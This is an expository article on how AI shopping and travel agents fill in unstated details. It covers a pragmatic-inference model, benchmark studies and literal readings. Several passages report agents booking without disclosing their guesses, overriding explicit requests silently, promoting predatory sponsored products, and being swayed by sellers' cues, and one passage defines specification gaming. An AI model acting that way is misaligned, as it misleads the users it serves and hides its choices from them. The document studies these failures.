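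The model has three layers. Let *m* be what the speaker wants and *u* the phrase she uses. The prior P(*m*) is the probability that she wants *m* before she says anything. T(*u*, *m*) is 1 if the phrase is literally true of *m* and 0 otherwise.

A literal listener rules out whatever the phrase excludes and otherwise keeps to the prior:

$$L_0(m \mid u) = \frac{T(u,m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} T(u,m')\,P(m')}$$

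A speaker chooses among the available phrases, favouring those that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning:

$$S_1(u \mid m) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,(\ln L_0(m \mid u) - C(u))\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\alpha\,(\ln L_0(m \mid u') - C(u'))\big)}$$

Here C(*u*) is the penalty for using the phrase *u*, which might reflect the effort of typing it, and α is the speaker's rationality, meaning how reliably she picks the best phrase. If α is 0, she picks at random.

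A pragmatic listener hears the phrase and reasons backwards to what such a speaker probably wanted:

$$L_1(m \mid u) = \frac{S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} S_1(u \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

Suppose a customer tells an agent to "get milk". The shop sells whole milk and oat milk, and 70% of customers who order one of them want whole. The customer could also have said "whole milk" or "oat milk". If we ignore the effort of saying each phrase and set α to 1, she chooses each phrase in proportion to the literal listener's chance of picking the milk she wants.

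If she wants whole milk, the literal listener would get it right with probability 0.7 on hearing "milk" and 1 on hearing "whole milk", so she says just "milk" with probability 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. If she wants oat milk, she says just "milk" with probability 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, because that word alone would more often get her the wrong carton. The pragmatic listener multiplies each figure by the prior for that kind of milk and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table also shows the calculation for a household that wants oat milk 80% of the time.

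| Step | Whole, typical customer | Oat, typical customer | Whole, oat household | Oat, oat household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that she says just "milk" | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Prior times chance | 0.288 | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.356 |
| Probability after hearing "milk" | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

For the typical customer, the probability of whole milk rises from 0.70 to about 0.81. The listener reasons from what the customer did not say, as under Levinson's Q principle, but concludes that she wants the usual kind of milk, as under his I principle. For the oat household, the same word and formulas raise the probability of oat milk from 0.80 to about 0.91.

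The rule makes the listener more confident in whatever was already more likely, so how good the guess is depends on what the listener knows about the speaker. If an agent assumes that a household that drinks oat milk buys what the shop's average customer buys, it will buy whole milk, and be more confident in that choice than if it had not reasoned about the wording of the request.

### Who supplies the alternatives

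The result of the milk calculation depends heavily on the assumed priors and list of phrases. If nobody in this shop says "whole milk" because customers just call it "milk", removing that phrase raises the probability of whole milk from 0.81 to 0.91 under the typical customer's priors. If a customer instead has a name for whole milk but calls oat milk just "milk", removing "oat milk" from the list lowers the probability of whole milk to 0.49, so an agent that chose whole milk would be wrong about half the time.

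Researchers usually write such lists by hand, which works for an experiment with two kinds of milk but not for a supermarket. They can also ask people, but this is expensive, and researchers have rarely done it for alternative phrases, as Tsvilodub and colleagues point out. Their method uses a language model to propose and judge the alternatives, while fixed rules carry out the reasoning. In three case studies, one of them on conversational implicatures, language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable as judges, and they did better on intuitive questions than on formal ones.

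For a shopping agent, the list of phrases therefore looks like an easier problem than the priors, since most agents already run on a language model. A language model may predict fairly well what most people mean by "milk", but the agent can learn that a particular household drinks oat milk only from past orders or a conversation with the principal.

### Whether people talk to a machine as they talk to a person

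All of these inferences assume that the speaker chooses her words with the listener in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many speakers who do not cooperate in Grice's sense, such as a defendant who answers a prosecutor with something true but misleading. This is less of a worry between an agent and its principal, who both want the order to go well, than when the agent reads a seller's page. For example, "Free cancellation available" suggests that the advertised rate includes free cancellation, and a hotel may be content to let the agent believe this even if the rate does not include it.

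A more awkward possibility is that a cooperative principal speaks differently to a machine. She may type as little as possible, as many people do in a search box. If she would never bother to add a word, its absence is no evidence of what she wants. The milk model can represent this habit as a penalty for each extra word. With a penalty of 1 for adding "whole" or "oat", the typical customer's "milk" raises the probability of whole milk from 0.70 to only 0.77. With a penalty of 3, it rises to only 0.72.

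The probability also depends on what the customer thinks the agent knows. The 0.91 for the oat household is based on her expecting the agent to know her habits. If the agent does know them but she thinks it knows only what the average customer buys, she is more likely to spell out "oat milk" when she wants it. A bare "milk" is then a sign that she wants something else this time, and the probability of oat milk falls from 0.80 to about 0.69.

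Clark's merchants were people talking to a person, so his results cannot show how users talk to agents. The few recorded requests to agents vary in how closely they resemble requests to a person. Fowler's request for eggs would have suited a human assistant, and so would Andrew's question about the waitlist in ABC's version. But the TechRadar journalist now attaches the same restrictions to every prompt, which he would not do when writing to a colleague. If he leaves out a detail, he may simply have expected his standard wording to cover it.

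## Silent assumptions: where the unstated details come from

A hotel search requires the number of adults. If the traveller didn't give it, the agent has to guess, and the source of the guess affects how likely it is to be right.

### Five sources of a guess

The wording of a request implies some of its unstated details. "Book a table for our anniversary" doesn't give a party size, but nearly every listener would reserve for two, and the speaker counts on that.

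When no convention settles a detail, a model can assume what a typical buyer would want. The instruction "get me a desk lamp" doesn't include a price, but a model's training data contains enough about lamps for it to treat $30 as normal and $400 as a probable mistake. Because this applies a guess about buyers in general to one person, the model can order whole milk for a household that drinks oat milk.

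An agent can make a more personal guess by using the principal's history. Past orders, saved addresses and a calendar can show that a household drinks oat milk, or that a traveller always pays extra for a refundable rate.

Websites also fill in unstated details. Many hotel sites open with two adults and one room already selected, and every site puts some result first. If the agent accepts these defaults, the merchant, whose interests differ from the traveller's, has in effect chosen the details she left out.

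The agent's tools can also force it to guess. Agents often operate other software through tool calls, which are structured messages with a named field for each detail. If the agent omits a required field, the call fails, so it has to enter a value even though the field doesn't indicate which one is right. The agent must take that value from convention, the typical buyer, the principal's history or the website, or make one up.

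### How a blank becomes a value

Suppose an agent is handling the earlier request, "Book me a cheap hotel near the conference next Friday." It has worked out that the conference is in Chicago on Friday 13 November, and its search tool requires the same details as Booking.com's. Its first call contains only the place and the check-in date, so the tool rejects it and lists the missing fields. The agent fills them in, tries again, gets a list of hotels and books one.

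| Field or choice | Value | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Booker's country | United States | The traveller's saved address |
| Check-in | 13 November | The request |
| Check-out | 14 November | The typical guest, because the field can't stay blank |
| Adults | 2 | The tool's sample request |
| Rooms | 1 | The word "me" |
| Highest price | $150 a night | The model's idea of a cheap hotel in Chicago |
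| Hotel | The first result | The website's ranking |
| Cancellation | Not allowed | The website's default rate |

Once the search succeeds, the agent has no particular reason to look at these values again. It can't mark the two adults as a guess in the search call, so they look the same in its log as the check-in date, which the traveller did give. When the agent later writes its summary, it may not distinguish its guesses from what the traveller said. It could avoid this by listing each guess before entering it in the form.

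### Inferences, defaults and inventions

A reasonable inference is a detail that the request and the situation support well enough for the principal to expect a competent assistant to supply it, such as booking one room when the request is for "me". An arbitrary default is a value the agent uses because it needs one, when nothing about this principal favours it over the alternatives. An invented fact is a claim the agent enters as true without evidence, such as a made-up passport number. The principal can accept an arbitrary default afterwards, but accepting a false passport number doesn't make it correct.

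When an agent assumes a one-night stay, it is hard to say whether the assumption is an inference or a default. The traveller named one day, which supports one night if the conference lasts a day. If the conference runs until Sunday, one night is an arbitrary guess, and the agent could have found the dates on the conference's website. Whether a guess is reasonable therefore depends partly on what the agent could easily have checked.

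Whether a detail the agent fills in is a default or an invented fact can depend on who reads the form. Suppose a hotel asks for an estimated arrival time and the agent enters 3 p.m. without knowing the guest's plans. This is a harmless default at a large hotel that ignores the answer, but it is an invented fact at a guesthouse where the owner comes in specially to hand over the key.

A reasonable inference can also shade into an invented fact. An agent that has seen two years of dairy-free grocery orders can reasonably ask a restaurant for a dairy-free menu. If it writes "allergic to milk" in the booking notes, it has invented a fact, because a vegan's orders would also be dairy-free. Writing "No dairy, please" falls between the two, since a careful kitchen may treat it as an allergy.

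### Why silence is a separate fault

If a traveller doesn't say how many nights she wants and the agent correctly guesses one, she gets her room but doesn't know that it guessed. She will therefore trust it just as much next time, when she wants three. A wrong guess does little harm if the agent reports it before paying. The agent can always tell her what it assumed, even if it can't know what she wants, so it makes sense to blame it for staying silent when nobody could blame it for the guess itself.

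The risk also grows with the number of guesses. If an agent makes five independent guesses and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole booking is right only 59% of the time. A traveller who can see all five guesses can correct any that are wrong.

The main objection to reporting every assumption is that nobody would read the full list, so the traveller could miss that the rate is non-refundable. This is a good reason for the agent to be selective. It should tell her what it assumed about the number of nights and guests and the refund terms, because a sensible person might have chosen differently and a mistake would be expensive. It can leave out routine details such as the currency and the bed linen.

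### Do agents notice that something is missing?

Three studies from 2026 removed details from requests to see what agents would do. None used shopping tasks, so they show how agents handle missing details in general rather than how often agents get an order wrong.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. They first compared the initial and final versions of questions in three junior researchers' chat logs. The initial versions tended to leave out the scope, the precise technical term or the kind of answer wanted. The team then removed such details from the questions in three research benchmarks and gave the edited questions to three agents. A language model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user about the missing detail, stated an assumption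 or showed no awareness that anything was missing.

The table gives the results for questions with all of these details removed. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

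On one benchmark, ResearchQA, the agents' scores for answering the original question fell by 60% to 65%, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. In one example, the mention of the operation was removed from a question about a nebulised drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and DR Tulu's answer drifted towards patients who cough up blood. A reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong, just as an agent can book the wrong hotel and still describe it accurately.

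When the researchers removed details, a larger share of the agents' search terms did not appear in the question, the earlier searches or the documents they had found. This suggests that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training to fill the gaps. For a shopping agent, that would be its picture of a typical buyer.

Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that did not acknowledge a gap. Wen and colleagues suspect that the agents detected mainly the more serious gaps. The test also had no user to correct a stated assumption, which is the main benefit of stating one.

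Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of missing information separately in *AM-BENCH*. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and made the goal, the context (details such as which files or sources to use) or the constraints of each either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and memory, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if it completed the original task and obeyed all its constraints, including any the agent had not been told about.

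| What the instructions lacked | Completed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Any constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When instructions left out the goal, most runs visibly failed. When they left out the constraints, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule, so the success rate was 0%. That score is harsh, since nobody can be expected to obey a rule they have never heard, and the researchers had provided tools that made the rules easy to break. But a traveller might forget to mention an employer's $180 hotel limit, and an agent that then books a room for $220 will report success. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did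 ask would have raised the success rate without constraints to only 3.2%.

In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues tested whether agents can make up for missing details by asking questions. They removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks to make 285 variants, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts, which was a condition for including the task. It solved 47 when details were missing, and 78 when details were missing but it could ask questions.

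How often an agent asked depended heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks but only 11% of its attempts at the coding tasks. It also asked more or less often depending on how the user was described. In one comparison, it asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. A shopping agent may therefore make more silent assumptions if its developer promises customers that it won't bother them.

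The two studies differ on whether vague words are worse than missing ones. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases like "an appropriate color" often led to confident wrong assumptions, while leaving a detail out entirely could make the agent notice the gap. In AM-Bench, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three categories. AM-Bench has the broader evidence, since Pu and colleagues compared ways of removing details on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash. But AM-Bench's ambiguous instructions may have contained more clues than a word like "cheap" does.

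### What agents choose when the choice is open

Experiments on shopping agents show what determines their choices when a buyer names only a type of product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and that it should choose what would suit "a typical person". They shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and labels to isolate the effect of each.

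The models filled in unstated preferences differently. Among the fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. According to the study's estimates, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. But when the instructions specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models almost always followed them.

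These were 2025 models, and their biases can change quickly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. People have position bias too. In an experiment on choosing songs, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found more of it in people than in most language models, which showed little.

Sellers can also influence the choice with a single sentence. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models pairs of matched headphones or coffee machines, one with an added line such as "Only a few left in stock." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With six of the cues, the models chose the cued product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60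 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. Some of that premium may reflect useful information, since a buyer may be glad to know that 10,000 people chose a product. The models had to choose one of the two products and couldn't ask the buyer anything.

Brand seems to matter mainly as a tiebreaker. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) analysed 14,395 trials and found that ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in how models ranked products, compared with 6.5% for position and 1.2% for brand. Allouah and colleagues found large position effects, but the two results are compatible because these shares depend on how much the products differ. Position hardly matters when one kettle has two stars and another has five, but it could decide the purchase when a shopper types "kettle" and gets eight decent ones.

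An agent may be less likely to choose products that a shop labels as sponsored, yet still recommend products that its own operator advertises. Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label in the shop reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. But in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which tested sponsored recommendations in chat assistants, ten open models promoted predatory sponsored products in 958 of 1,000 trials. On a separate measure, a short request for a neutral comparison table cut the rate at which open models recommended sponsored options by a factor of 47.

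A clarifying question can be biased too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform that asks about the one feature where a sponsored product excels. Even if the user answers truthfully and the agent follows her answer, she may never get to mention the feature she cares about most. The evidence so far comes from a synthetic test and does not show harm to real shoppers.

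A choice may be arbitrary if it changes when the same person asks again. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 real product questions, typically eight words long, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. The recommended products often changed between attempts, but ChatGPT still expressed a personal preference in 79% of the responses that recommended something. The variation does the buyer no harm if several products suit her equally well, but "my pick" suggests a firmer basis for the choice than there seems to have been.

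### Does purchase history solve the problem?

If agents guess badly because they don't know the buyer, they could learn from her past purchases. MBI Deep Dives' *The Promise and Pitfall of Agentic Commerce* makes a version of this argument. Its writer was unwilling to let an agent buy anything after reading about agents' biases, but thought one might become truly personal by watching him make decisions for weeks or months.

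An agent that infers unstated details from past purchases assumes that those purchases reflect what the principal wanted, that the new purchase is for the same person and purpose, that her needs have not changed, and that nobody else's orders are mixed in with hers. These assumptions usually hold for coffee and washing powder, so an agent that reorders the same brand will mostly be right.

A buyer's purchase history can mislead an agent when the purchase is a gift. Suppose a woman who has bought twenty pairs of size 38 shoes asks her agent for "walking boots, by Saturday" and doesn't mention that they are for her father's birthday. Her history is excellent evidence of her own size but not of his, and a longer history would make the agent more confident in the wrong size.

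Needs also change, sometimes predictably. A parent who has ordered size 2 nappies for three months will soon need size 3, so an agent that repeats the last order will eventually buy the wrong size. Other changes don't appear in the order history. Someone diagnosed with coeliac disease this morning still has a history full of ordinary bread. Durable goods pose a related problem, as in the example of the second snowboard.

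A shared account mixes several people's habits. If one partner eats meat and the other is vegetarian, their order history may show sausages most weeks, which is a bad guide to what the vegetarian wants when she asks for "something for dinner tonight". The agent needs to know who is asking and who will eat, and past orders do not show this.

It is also unclear how well current models can learn from watching people shop. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark built from 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which the best model working from a prompt alone predicted the user's next action 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the real shoppers did. However, predicting the next click is harder than predicting a brand of coffee, and a model trained on one person's choices might do better.

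Finally, the history may contain the agent's own guesses. Suppose an agent orders whole milk without asking, because the average customer buys it, and the household drinks it rather than complain. After a month, the history contains four orders of whole milk, which now count as evidence of what this household prefers. To prevent this, the agent would have to record which details the principal chose and which it filled in itself.

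## Literal readings: meeting the words and missing the purpose

An agent that guesses nothing can still go wrong by reading an instruction too literally. Suppose a traveller writes, "Book me the cheapest flight to Denver on Tuesday. I'm meeting a client there at 2 p.m." The cheapest flight costs $89 and lands at 4:40 p.m., while another costs $112 and lands at 11:15 a.m. An agent that buys the $89 ticket has followed the instruction word for word, but the traveller will miss her meeting.

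### What counts as a literal reading

A purchase that follows the words of an instruction but defeats their purpose counts as a literal reading only if the purpose was evident and the agent could have served it. A purpose is evident if a competent assistant would have recognised it from the same information, including anything the assistant could easily have looked up. If the traveller had never mentioned her meeting and it wasn't in any calendar the agent could open, the $89 ticket would have been a reasonable purchase that turned out badly.

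The $112 flight follows the instruction even though a cheaper one exists, because people normally use "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option that would do, just as "everyone has arrived" means everyone who was invited. The agent should buy the cheapest of the flights that work for the meeting.

The traveller could also miss her meeting for reasons that have nothing to do with how the agent read her request.

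| Explanation | How the traveller misses her meeting | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | The agent doesn't use the meeting time to rule out late flights | Connecting the meeting to the arrival time |
| Specification gaming | The agent exploits a developer's score that rewards low fares and ignores arrival times | A better score |
| Malicious compliance | The agent understands the purpose and uses the wording to defeat it | An agent with different motives |
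| Honest inability | The agent finds no flight that lands in time, and tells her so | A better search tool, if an earlier flight exists |

Specification gaming can cause literal readings. If a developer trains an agent on a score that ignores arrival times, the agent may learn to ignore them. The Australian Signals Directorate applied its definition of specification gaming to the gym case, and that definition is broad enough to cover both the gaming and the literal reading. The narrower sense is more useful here because it helps the developer find the fault.

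An employee who resentfully books the late flight on purpose is engaging in malicious compliance. A literal reading would produce the same receipt, so only evidence that the agent had understood the purpose of the instruction could distinguish the two. Nothing in the six reported cases suggests malice.

### A benchmark of unstated requirements

In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), Sirdeshmukh and Wetter of Labelbox, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how well agents satisfy requirements that users expect but don't state. Their benchmark has 205 scenarios, each with a simple request to an agent that controls a simulated iPhone.

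| Category | Scenarios | Example request | What the user left unsaid | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | "Turn on Do Not Disturb", during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts may need to get through | 51.4% |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | "Delete old documents to free up space" | Some old files are still in use or have no backup | 50.0% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | "Forward the project email thread to the new vendor" | The thread contains internal comments on pricing | 47.8% |
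| Accessibility | 33 | "Help me set up video calling with my grandmother" | The user has poor eyesight and needs larger text | 48.5% |

The agent receives the request and a list of apps and settings it can inspect or change. It acts one step at a time, for up to 50 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following a file that specifies the result of each action. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of criteria, usually three to five. The agent passes only if it meets all of them.

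GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the criteria on average, so many of its failures were partial. Newer models did not always beat older ones. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%.

These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. A model revised the scenarios until another model failed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one scored 100%. This excluded every scenario that all the models passed, and so probably most of the requests that people actually make. It also ensured that at least one model could solve each remaining scenario.

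The benchmark also has little to do with shopping. Its scenarios draw on 303 iPhone actions, including sending a payment and requesting a ride, but not ordering groceries or booking a room. And the agents couldn't ask the user questions, which some might sensibly have done.

The reasons for failure apply to booking better than the pass rates do. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some criteria but missed others, although it could have found the information it needed. Many agents acted before looking for it. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on in the phone's settings. A single lookup would have shown that the sound was playing through an Apple TV, which had its own caption settings. Eight models made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved such a connection. A booking agent makes a similar mistake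 when it buys a ticket without checking the traveller's calendar.

Other agents did only part of the job. When two colleagues wanted to share a pair of earbuds, agents sent the full sound to each earbud 89% of the time, but they also balanced the volume only 11% of the time. An agent booking travel might similarly choose a flight that lands before the meeting but leaves too little time to get across Denver.

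Agents also made no plan to undo the change in 64% of the scenarios with requests that applied only for a limited time, such as reducing motion on the screen during a video-editing session. The shopping equivalent would be to sign up for a monthly delivery plan to get free delivery on one order and never cancel the plan.

Some failures may come from a lack of knowledge rather than a literal reading. In one scenario, the agent had to know that live captions don't support Swahili and that British English is the right fallback in Kenya. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the scenario may test knowledge of iPhones more than understanding of users.

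### Newer models

Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, a leaderboard for the same scenarios, includes some later models. Claude Opus 4.6 leads, passing 52.7% of them, or 53.2% when set to reason for longer. Its successor, Opus 4.7, passed 42.4%, and GPT-5.4 only 27.3%. The margins of error are mostly six or seven points, so Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2-pro could be chance, but scores have not risen steadily with newer models.

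More reasoning made little difference, changing no model's pass rate by more than 3.5 points in the leaderboard's table. The accompanying text reports a gain of 18.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the table shows a drop of half a point.

Opus 4.7 took an average of 4.6 steps per scenario, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.6, which fits the idea that agents fail because they don't look around enough. But Gemini 3 Flash took the most steps of any model, 5.9, and passed only 30.2% of scenarios, so what an agent looks at must matter too.

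The leaderboard doesn't cover the models of autumn 2026. The nearest evidence on those comes from *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), which gave 25 models collections of letters, receipts and logbook notes that each hid a logic puzzle. In one condition, the model had to work out the task for itself, establish all the facts and take the action that the documents' rules required. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 22.0%, although Opus 5.5 had the second-best score for recovering facts.

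If this carries over to bookings, an agent could have the meeting in its notes and still buy the late ticket. However, Opus 5.5 averaged only 39.8% over all three conditions, including the one that stated the question, so identifying the task was only part of its difficulty. The puzzles are also very different from ordinary requests, since the prompt tells the model that there is something to figure out and nobody gives a booking agent that hint.

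### Do language models prefer literal meanings?

One possible cause of literal readings is that an agent's language model favours literal meanings. Early tests suggested this. In 2023 Jennifer Hu and colleagues gave models short stories and asked what a character meant by a remark. When the character broke one of Grice's maxims to make a point, the models generally gave the literal meaning a higher probability than the intended one, according to *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025). A 2024 study in Korean found a similar bias. Also in 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no.

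Reminding models about pragmatics can improve their results. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) used 520 multiple-choice questions from the test by Hu and colleagues. In one, Samantha calls her fiancé innocent and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The correct answer is that her father thinks she is wrong about her fiancé. Adding a short summary of Grice's theory to the prompt raised every tested model's accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points and took GPT-4o above the human average.

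The gain was largest for irony, which is rare in shopping instructions. The gain for indirect requests was smaller but consistent. To test whether any scholarly-sounding instruction would work as well, Sato and colleagues also told models to reason with graph theory, or with an invented theory in which meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speakers stand. None of these prompts beat the full summaries of real pragmatic theories. This suggests that the models already had some of the ability but didn't always use it.

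Training can reduce the bias too. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own practice questions and answer them by comparing what the speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else. They then trained the model on the answers it judged correct. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 81.7% to 85.8% on questions from the test by Hu and colleagues, where people score 86.4%, and from 82.7% to 86.5% on the test by Ruis and colleagues, which is about the human average.

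Park and colleagues analyzed wrong answers and found that errors from taking a remark too literally fell from 30 to 15, while errors from inferring something the story did not support did not fall. A model can therefore get better at recognizing implied meaning without making fewer unsupported inferences.

These tests are easier than shopping in some respects. The question usually signals that a remark has a hidden meaning, the story contains the relevant context, and the model often only has to recognise the right answer in a list. A booking agent has to notice on its own that the meeting affects the choice of flight, and it may have to open the calendar to learn about the meeting. A model that scores as well as people on implied meaning could therefore still book the late flight. For current agents, failing to find or notice the relevant context seems a likelier explanation for that mistake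 than a general preference for literal meanings.

Looking for the need behind a question takes extra work. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated town where a user might ask "where is Lin Wei?" because he wants to know whether she is free to talk. Her location is public, but the agent needs a tool to find out whether she is busy. Before using any tools, the system writes down the literal question and the needs that might lie behind it, then rates the gap between them from 0 to 1. It can make more lookups when the gap is larger.

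A language model scored how well the answers to 100 such questions covered the hidden need, on a scale from 0 to 1. A "literal" agent, which saw only public information, scored 0.223. An ordinary agent with tools scored 0.733, and AURA scored 0.804. The literal agent's score is weak evidence about literal reading because that agent had no tools and could hardly have done better. It is fairer to compare the two agents with tools, and there the extra step added about 0.07.

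But when people compared the two agents' answers, they rated AURA's significantly lower on factual accuracy. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues conclude that a larger share of their content was unsupported by what the agent had looked up. They suggest that such a system should assert only what a lookup returned. The underlying model, GPT-4o mini, was old by 2026, so a newer model might add fewer unsupported claims.

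### The argument for literal reading

Since looking for hidden purposes can go wrong, a developer might prefer an agent that does exactly what it is told. The argument has four premises:

1. Literal reading is predictable, because the same words lead to the same purchase.
2. It is checkable, because anyone can compare the receipt with the request.
3. Third parties can't easily bend it, because the agent takes its instructions from the principal's words alone.
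4. It respects what the principal chose to say.

If these are true, the agent should follow the words, and people who want more should say more.

A literal reading is predictable only if the words have one literal meaning, and often they don't. A "flight on Tuesday" could leave on Tuesday or arrive on Tuesday. The principal also needs to be able to predict the purchase herself, and she will probably expect what a human assistant would do. Most of Clark's merchants volunteered their closing time when asked a yes-or-no question. Someone used to such help would be surprised by an agent that books her a flight she can't use. The claim that literal readings are predictable is more convincing for a standing order, such as the same coffee every month, because the principal knows from experience what the words will get her.

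Checking the receipt against the request, which anyone can do, would not catch the problem with the $89 ticket. Purposes are harder to check, but the criteria in *Implicit Intelligence* show that it is possible. One criterion is that the agent looked at a file's backup status before deleting anything. Someone had to write those criteria in advance, which no traveller will do for every trip. But before buying, the agent could write down the purpose it inferred, such as "must land by noon for the 2 p.m. meeting". The traveller could then check both the inference and the flight.

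It is reasonable to worry that an agent looking for clues about what its principal wants might take them from a seller, such as a hotel page claiming that conference guests prefer the executive suite. A literal agent would be less influenced by that claim, but it would still have to read the page, and a seller can write a listing to match the wording of a request. For example, a hotel ten miles from the conference can call itself the Conference Inn. A better defence than literal reading is to infer the purpose only from what the principal has provided, such as the request, her calendar and earlier messages, and to use sellers' pages only for facts about what they sell.

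The argument that literal readings respect the principal's words is harder to answer, because an agent that claims to know what she really wants can use that claim to justify anything. But she chose her words expecting the agent to understand them, and she mentioned the meeting so that the agent would take it into account. Ignoring it doesn't respect her choice. The argument does hold when the agent's idea of her purpose contradicts something she said explicitly.

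### Overriding an odd request

Suppose a traveller asks for a flight to Boston with a nine-hour layover in Chicago. The agent books a direct flight at the same price, assuming that nobody wants to spend nine hours at an airport. She wanted the layover so she could have lunch with her sister. The agent was right to look for a purpose behind the words, as it should have in the Denver case, but it inferred a purpose that her words ruled out. If it doesn't mention the change, it has also silently assumed that she didn't mean what she wrote.

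Some odd requests are mistakes. Suppose twelve customers order 100 lemons. Ten of them wanted 10 and typed an extra zero, and the other two are caterers. An agent that changed every order to 10 would be right ten times out of twelve, but it would leave each caterer 90 lemons short. If it asked about the quantity before paying, all twelve customers could get what they wanted with one short reply each. The high chance of a mistake is a good reason for the agent to mention it, but not to change the order on its own.

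The wording also affects how likely a mistake is. A stray zero takes one keystroke, but someone who means Australia is unlikely to type "Sydney, Nova Scotia" by accident. Under Levinson's version of the maxim of manner, unusual wording suggests an unusual situation. An agent should therefore be least willing to doubt the details the principal took the most trouble to specify.

It is unclear how often agents override explicit requests, partly because benchmarks tend to reward inference without penalising excessive inference. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark of 125 tasks, tests whether agents connect facts in their memory to requests that don't mention them. The paper acknowledges that "over-eagerness costs nothing" under its scoring, so an agent could warn users too often without losing points. *Implicit Intelligence* has a related weakness. Its criteria do forbid some actions, but every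 scenario contains an unstated requirement, so an agent that always suspected one would always be right.

*Keep It InMind* proposes negative controls as a remedy. These are tasks where the agent should not draw the extra inference. For example, a tester could repeat the Denver flight request with the meeting moved to Wednesday afternoon. The $89 ticket would then be the right one, and an agent that still bought the earlier flight would waste $23 of the traveller's money.

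## Substitutes, brands and quantities in grocery orders

When a shop runs out of an item, whoever fills the order can't follow it exactly and has to either leave the item out or find something that would serve the customer nearly as well. Online grocers have dealt with this for years, using human pickers who collect orders from the shelves and, more recently, software that advises them. An AI agent that buys groceries faces the same problem, and much of what grocers have learned applies to it.

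### What happens at the empty shelf

A product can be in stock when the customer orders it and gone when the picker reaches the shelf, hours or days later. Retailers can ask her what she wants instead, but Hoang and Breugelmans (2022) point out in *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock* that slow replies delay packing and delivery. Many retailers therefore collect instructions in advance.

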